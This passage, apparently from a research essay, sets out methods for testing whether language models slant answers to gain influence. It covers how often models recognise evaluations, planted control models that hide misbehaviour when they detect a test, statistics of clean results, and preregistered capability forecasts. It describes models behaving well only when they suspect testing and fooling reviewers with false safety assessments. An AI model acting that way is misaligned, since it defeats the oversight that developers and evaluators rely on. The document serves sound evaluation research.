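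A model may have read about the test, which Krueger warned could happen with his own unit test. He suggested hiding the same incentive in more complex environments. According to a summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge about evaluations, picked up in training, may make models behave more safely even when they never mention a test. To check for this, the researcher can run new, unpublished versions of the questions alongside the published ones. If a model shifts by six points on the new questions and not at all on the published ones, the lack of a shift is probably due to the model's familiarity with the published questions.

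### How often models recognise tests

Test recognition is the hardest of these problems, and current models can already tell tests from ordinary use fairly well. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

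Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of three companies did better than its predecessors:

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Anthropic's rise is between a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a larger, newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, so either size or release date could explain it. Size seems to matter too. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect test contexts better, and that the improvement follows a power law.

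Small differences between models' scores mean little. Li and colleagues found that every judge considered transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 more like real use than those written by any other model, and that badly chosen questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. They also asked directly whether each transcript was a test, so their scores are closer to an upper limit on recognition than to a measure of what models notice unprompted.

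Studies differ widely on how often models recognise, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming, and Anthropic's report that such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in tests that gave models chances to exploit badly specified tasks.

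A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for recognition in the internal activity of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple detector separated test prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, although at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs showed no sign of recognition. The detector's score barely predicted which outputs would mention a test. The detector results are for the best layer of each model, which makes it look more accurate, and it may partly have picked up differences in style between test questions and chats.

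### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may still behave as usual. Nayan and colleagues (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. Experiments on whether models act on that recognition have produced different results. When Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour changed. Knecht and colleagues did something similar with open reasoning models and found small effects at most.

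In the experiment closest to an answerer's situation, Betley and colleagues told the model at the start of some charity bets that the prompt was part of an evaluation of its behaviour. The lean almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly the other way. They infer that the models had not already been treating the bet as a test, because then telling them so would have changed nothing. This supports their positive result, but the same models could have passed a more obvious test.

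A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that an unsafe model would have failed the test. An unsafe model can pass by recognising the test and behaving well because of it. More capable models are better at recognising tests, so a clean result from one is weaker evidence of safety than the same result from a less capable model, unless the tests become more realistic at the same pace. This problem matters most for the waiting version of the threshold view. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

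Recognition can distort positive results as well. A model may misbehave because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

### Planting the behaviour to see if the test finds it

To learn how often a test misses influence-seeking, a researcher can plant it. Suppose she trains 50 models to seek influence in known ways. Some raise their forecasts when more donors will read them, some favour one charity, and some slant their answers only for gullible readers. Her test catches 30 of these positive controls and misses 20. It also passes 95 of 100 ordinary models. The weight of a clean result is then

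chance that an ordinary model passes / chance that a planted model passes = 0.95 / 0.40 ≈ 2.4

Planted models fail the test 60 per cent of the time and ordinary ones 5 per cent, so a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is innocent by about 2.4. Someone who thought innocence and guilt equally likely would become 70 per cent confident that the model is innocent, and someone who began at 90 per cent would reach about 95.5. A failed test is stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds of guilt by 12.

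Fifty planted models are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. With 30 caught, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent, which gives a ratio between about 1.8 and 3.4 for a clean result. The uncertainty is larger still if all 50 came from one training recipe. The calculation also assumes that none of the ordinary models is a real case, but some of the five that failed may be, and so may some of the 95 that passed.

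The planted models here make no attempt to hide. Suppose a real influence-seeker behaves perfectly whenever it recognises the test, and otherwise passes 40 per cent of the time:

| Share of tests it recognises | Chance that it passes | Weight of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 26% | 56% | 1.7 |
| 54% | 72% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 94% | 1.0 |

The two middle rows roughly correspond to the lowest and highest scores in *EvalDetectBench*. If a model's suspicion follows bell curves of equal width for tests and ordinary conversations, and it wrongly suspects one ordinary conversation in twenty, it recognises about 26 per cent of tests at an AUROC of 0.76 and about 54 per cent at 0.89. The table shows a bad case because real models may act on their suspicions less consistently.

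### Why natural cases may be harder to catch

Even without test recognition, 2.4 is probably too high. A researcher can only plant behaviour that she has thought of, and she probably designed her test with the same behaviour in mind. Training for a single habit also tends to make it strong and frequent, while a natural tendency might affect one question in fifty. Developers also notice and correct obvious misbehaviour before release, so the remaining natural cases are those that ordinary checks miss. These arguments don't measure the effect, but it could be large. If the test missed 70 per cent of natural cases instead of 40, the weight of a clean result would fall to about 1.4.

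A researcher can measure how sensitive the test is by planting the behaviour in models at several strengths and reporting the weakest strength that the test reliably detects. Another team can train these models and mix them with ordinary ones, without telling her which are which or what to look for.

Some planted models should also hide their slant when they recognise a test. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when it recognised a test, so the hints are a visible marker of recognition. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 study that used such a model to find cases where the hints appeared without any mention of a test. A researcher could train a forecaster to slant its numbers except when it recognises a test, and to add a similar marker when it does. If the marker appears in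 most of its answers, the test is too easy to recognise.

### A checklist for published studies

A reader can put these questions to any study that claims to have found influence-seeking or its absence:

1. Did the researchers state in advance which answers would shift, in which direction and under which condition?
2. Did they compare the important sentence with neutral text of the same length and position, and also reverse the consequences?
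3. Is the correct answer known, and could the added sentence be relevant to it?
4. Did they ask the same question several times under an unchanged prompt, to see how much the answers vary by chance?
5. Do they report the uncertainty of their results? *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
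6. Are the comparisons independent? The significance test in *Context Over Content* treats its comparisons like separate coin tosses, but each baseline figure serves for three of them, so one that was high by chance would make all three look lenient.
7. If the result is clean, did the model understand its influence, could it have found a better-scoring answer when told to, and did it prefer one of the outcomes?
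8. Does the effect also appear in an unfamiliar setting and in unpublished versions of the questions?
9. Did the researchers measure test recognition, and do they say how they scored it and out of how many answers? A search of the model's written reasoning is not enough, because a model can recognise a test silently.
10. How many planted cases did the test catch, how strong were they, and did the people running the test know about them?

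Few studies will satisfy all ten questions. The second and third matter most for a positive result, because most of the innocent explanations fail one of them. The last matters most for a clean result, because without a catch rate a reader can't tell whether the result should raise the odds of innocence tenfold or leave them unchanged.

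## Fitting the curves and deciding between the views

Answers to all ten questions still describe only the models tested. The continuity and threshold views disagree about how influence-seeking changes with capability, so researchers have to combine results from many models and examine the shape of the trend.

### One response per model

The researcher first reduces each model's leverage test to one number, such as its average shift at a leverage of 0.4 compared with zero. She plots this number against a capability measure that she chose before seeing any results. Then she fits a flat line, a curve that rises smoothly, and a curve that stays flat up to some level and then bends upwards. Suppose six models gave these invented results, each with a standard error of 0.7 points:

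| Capability score | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 (next model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured shift | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6.1 | ? |
| No trend | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Smooth, growing 2.5-fold per step | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Bend at 140 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 8.9 |

The flat line is more than four points too low for the strongest model. The other two curves are within one standard error of every result. The bend fits slightly better than the smooth curve, but it has three parameters instead of two, which makes a close fit easier. A fairer comparison would leave out one model at a time and check how well each curve predicts it. Even this would settle little with only six models, but the curves' predictions for the next model differ by more than six points, so testing that model could help decide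 between them.

The average shift and the scatter of the answers should have separate plots, because forecasts that move ten points in random directions don't steer people toward any particular outcome. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) distinguishes consistent errors from incoherent ones and finds that larger models are often more incoherent.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) give a template for pooling results. At the UK AI Security Institute, they collected about 629,000 responses from 23 models in 11 staged workplace scenarios, varying twelve features of the scenarios independently. They then fitted a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each pair of model and scenario. They measured effects as odds ratios, so a rise from 1 to 2 per cent counts as roughly equal to a rise from 33 to 50 per cent.

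The feature closest to leverage was whether misbehaving would achieve its purpose. It had little effect, which the researchers take as some evidence that consequences don't strongly drive misbehaviour, though the models may not have noticed the hint. The influence of strategic features as a group did not change as capability rose. More capable models did respond more to conflicts between their goals and people's, but in one scenario they often did so by asking the user for clarification before sending an urgent email.

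Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no misbehaviour, so they altered the scenarios until some appeared. Such tuning can create a false effect. If a researcher adjusts only the high-leverage version of a question until a model slants its answer, the slant will probably be smaller in the low-leverage version, whatever its cause. The team reduced this risk by testing its changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

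The fit also has to account for differences between model families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared a small and a large model from each of two families. In 12.5 per cent of cases the larger gpt-oss model was unsafe where the smaller one was safe, while in 16.2 per cent the larger Qwen3.6 model was safe where the smaller one failed. Pooling such families could cause opposite trends to cancel out.

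A study may also find no trend just because it tested few models. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.07 between capability rank and misaligned messages across twelve models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

### Capability measures in late 2026

The best-known measure is the time horizon from the research non-profit METR. It is the time a skilled human would need for software tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least useful for the strongest models. Values from different editions aren't comparable either. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, its estimates for two versions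 of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent.

Equal steps on this scale are not equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If influence-seeking rose steadily with ability, plotting it against time horizons could show a flat stretch followed by a bend. Also, the human times for 29 per cent of the tasks are expert estimates instead of measurements.

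The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, so the predicted score is 50 per cent when C equals D. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and a single number can't show where a model is stronger or weaker. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than the method predicted and worse on one involving images. The index still predicted the logarithm of METR's horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85).

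Narrower measures can distinguish the newest models. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) adapts Epoch's method to computer science research and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, followed by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. But skill at such research may be only weakly related to skill at predicting donors. The best measure for the reader-prediction version of the threshold view would be how accurately a model predicts readers' reactions when its answer has no influence. The researcher could use that as her main measure and repeat the analysis with Epoch's index as a check.

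### What small numbers can hide

If a model gives no slanted answers in 300 trials, its true rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. In general, the upper limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

Running more trials is often a poor way to get more evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent as at 0.05 per cent, so it barely distinguishes the two rates. If a procedure drew harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one clean result from it would provide as much evidence as clean results on about 4,400 of those prompts.

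Early growth also shows little about where a trend will end. Suppose the share of slanted answers is 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 per cent over four generations. Continued doubling would give 8 and then 16 per cent. An S-curve that levels off at 10 per cent would give about 0.5, 1.1, 2.2 and 4 per cent over the same four generations, then 6.1 and 7.8. With 1,000 answers per model, the standard error at 2 per cent is about 0.4 points, so both curves fit the first four results. Doubling must eventually stop, because a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, but the data don't show when.

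There is a real dispute of this kind over METR's time horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve whose growth began to slow in June 2025. Its squared error was about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential, but they had fitted their curve to minimise this error, and METR had not fitted its own that way. They concluded that data alone could not rule out either curve. *METR Time Horizons* instead reports that growth sped up, from about threefold a year before 2024 to tenfold afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian still describe the growth as exponential in a series that runs to Claude Mythos in May 2026, which counts against a slowdown as early as June 2025.

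Gradual growth in a skill can also look like a threshold in its outcomes. Suppose a false safety assessment causes harm only if it fools ten reviewers, who judge it independently:

| Chance of fooling each reviewer | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of fooling all ten | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

Measuring each step would show steady growth in the skill, while recording only completed harms would show almost nothing until the skill was well developed. Supporters of both views could claim this result, so they need to agree beforehand whether they are predicting the skill or the harm. Real reviewers also share blind spots, so the chance of fooling all ten is higher than in the table.

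### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers have argued about a similar effect in language models since 2023. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei recalls that he and his colleagues defined emergent abilities as ones absent from small models but present in large ones. They considered such abilities hard to predict from smaller models' performance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the apparent jumps came from the choice of metric. If a model must get every digit of a sum right to earn a mark, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden rise in marks, for the same reason as with the ten reviewers. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three used metrics that give credit for partly correct sums, the improvement looked gradual.

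Other researchers found jumps that remained when they changed the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two multiple-choice tests. Performance still began to improve only once the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also criticised the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent score only 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the obvious leap from 20 to 90.

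Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that partly supports both sides. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not, even on a continuous metric. The share that had learned it rose gradually with size. A researcher with one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on luck. The study also found a real threshold, a minimum size below which no model succeeded, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

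If influence-seeking develops in the same way, a jump between two released models could be partly chance, and outsiders can't retrain either model to check. They can at least avoid creating a jump by measuring the shift in points instead of counting answers above a cut-off.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

An answerer that slants one answer in 10,000 will probably pass an ordinary test, but could still mislead many people if millions use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks by measuring the probability of a bad answer to each test question. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to the highest they would expect in a much larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor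 of ten of the true value. The method assumes that the later questions are of the same kind as the test questions.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives bad answers more often. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model slants 20 per cent of its answers, and these have an average weight of 1/2,000. The original model's rate is then 0.2 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it also worked for sycophancy.

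Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change a question's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a researcher needs many versions of each question. She also needs access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders lack for most leading models. Both methods extrapolate to more questions or answers from the same model, so they can make each generation's point on the curve more accurate, but they don't predict the next generation's point.

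### Registering predictions for the next generation

The curves disagree most about models that nobody has tested yet, so supporters of each view should commit to predictions before the next generation appears. They could follow these steps:

1. An independent team writes new questions, keeps them unpublished, and fixes the leverage levels, the response to measure and the capability measure.
2. The two sides define the next generation, for example as the first model in a named family to score ten points higher on Epoch's index than the last one tested.
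3. Each side divides the possible results into the same bands and gives every band a probability of at least 5 per cent, to allow for a flawed test.
4. The team runs the test on release. It declares the round void if the model fails the comprehension questions or recognises more tests than an agreed limit.
5. Everyone updates their odds with the likelihood ratio for the band that occurred. Sibling models count as one result.

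The predictions should refer to a level of capability rather than a date, because predictions tied to dates can quickly prove wrong. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had earlier predicted that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, but they now estimate that it is probably already 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

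*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows that registration can work on a small scale. Howe recorded each prediction before the data existed and found an early signal that appeared about 84 per cent of the way to a new ability. A forecasting rule based on this signal succeeded in all five runs of a blind test. Howe also reported four cases in which results met the criteria for abandoning an idea. The models were small, and the abilities had known precursors. An experimenter studying influence-seeking would first have to find its precursors.

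A registered rule can still be a bad one. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) rejected a smooth rise in one skill because neighbouring models in four product lines differed on it by more than a set amount. But neighbouring models may be far apart in capability, so a smooth curve could produce the same gaps.

### One round with invented numbers

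Suppose the two sides agree to measure the next model's shift at a leverage of 0.4, with a standard error of 0.7 points. An observer gives each view a 50% probability and splits it equally among that view's versions. The probabilities below and the measured shift of 2.6 points are invented.

| Version | Starting weight | Below 1.5 points | 1.5 to 5 points | Above 5 points | Weight after the result |
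|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity: persistence | 25.0% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Continuity: gradual rise | 25.0% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 70.6% |
| Threshold: reader prediction | 16.7% | 50% | 15% | 35% | 11.8% |
| Threshold: waiting | 16.7% | 85% | 10% | 5% | 7.8% |
| Threshold: abrupt goals | 16.7% | 80% | 5% | 15% | 3.9% |

The result falls in the middle band. Multiplying the gradual claim's starting weight by its probability for that band gives 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15. The products for all five claims add up to 0.2125, so the gradual claim's new weight is 0.15 / 0.2125, or 70.6 per cent.

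For each view as a whole, the average probability of this band was 32.5 per cent under the continuity view and 10 per cent under the threshold view. The odds therefore move from even to 3.25 to 1 in favour of the continuity view, and its probability rises from 50 to about 76 per cent. This is still bad news about safety, because the probability of the persistence claim has fallen from 25 to 6 per cent. A developer who heard only that the continuity view had gained support might be wrongly reassured.

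A shift below 1.5 points would have lowered the probability of the continuity view only from 50 to about 46 per cent, and a shift above 5 points would have lowered it to about 29. The observer can calculate before the test that a shift below 1.5 points has a 66 per cent chance. The most likely outcome would therefore hardly change the odds between the views, so the two sides should look for a test on which their predictions differ more.
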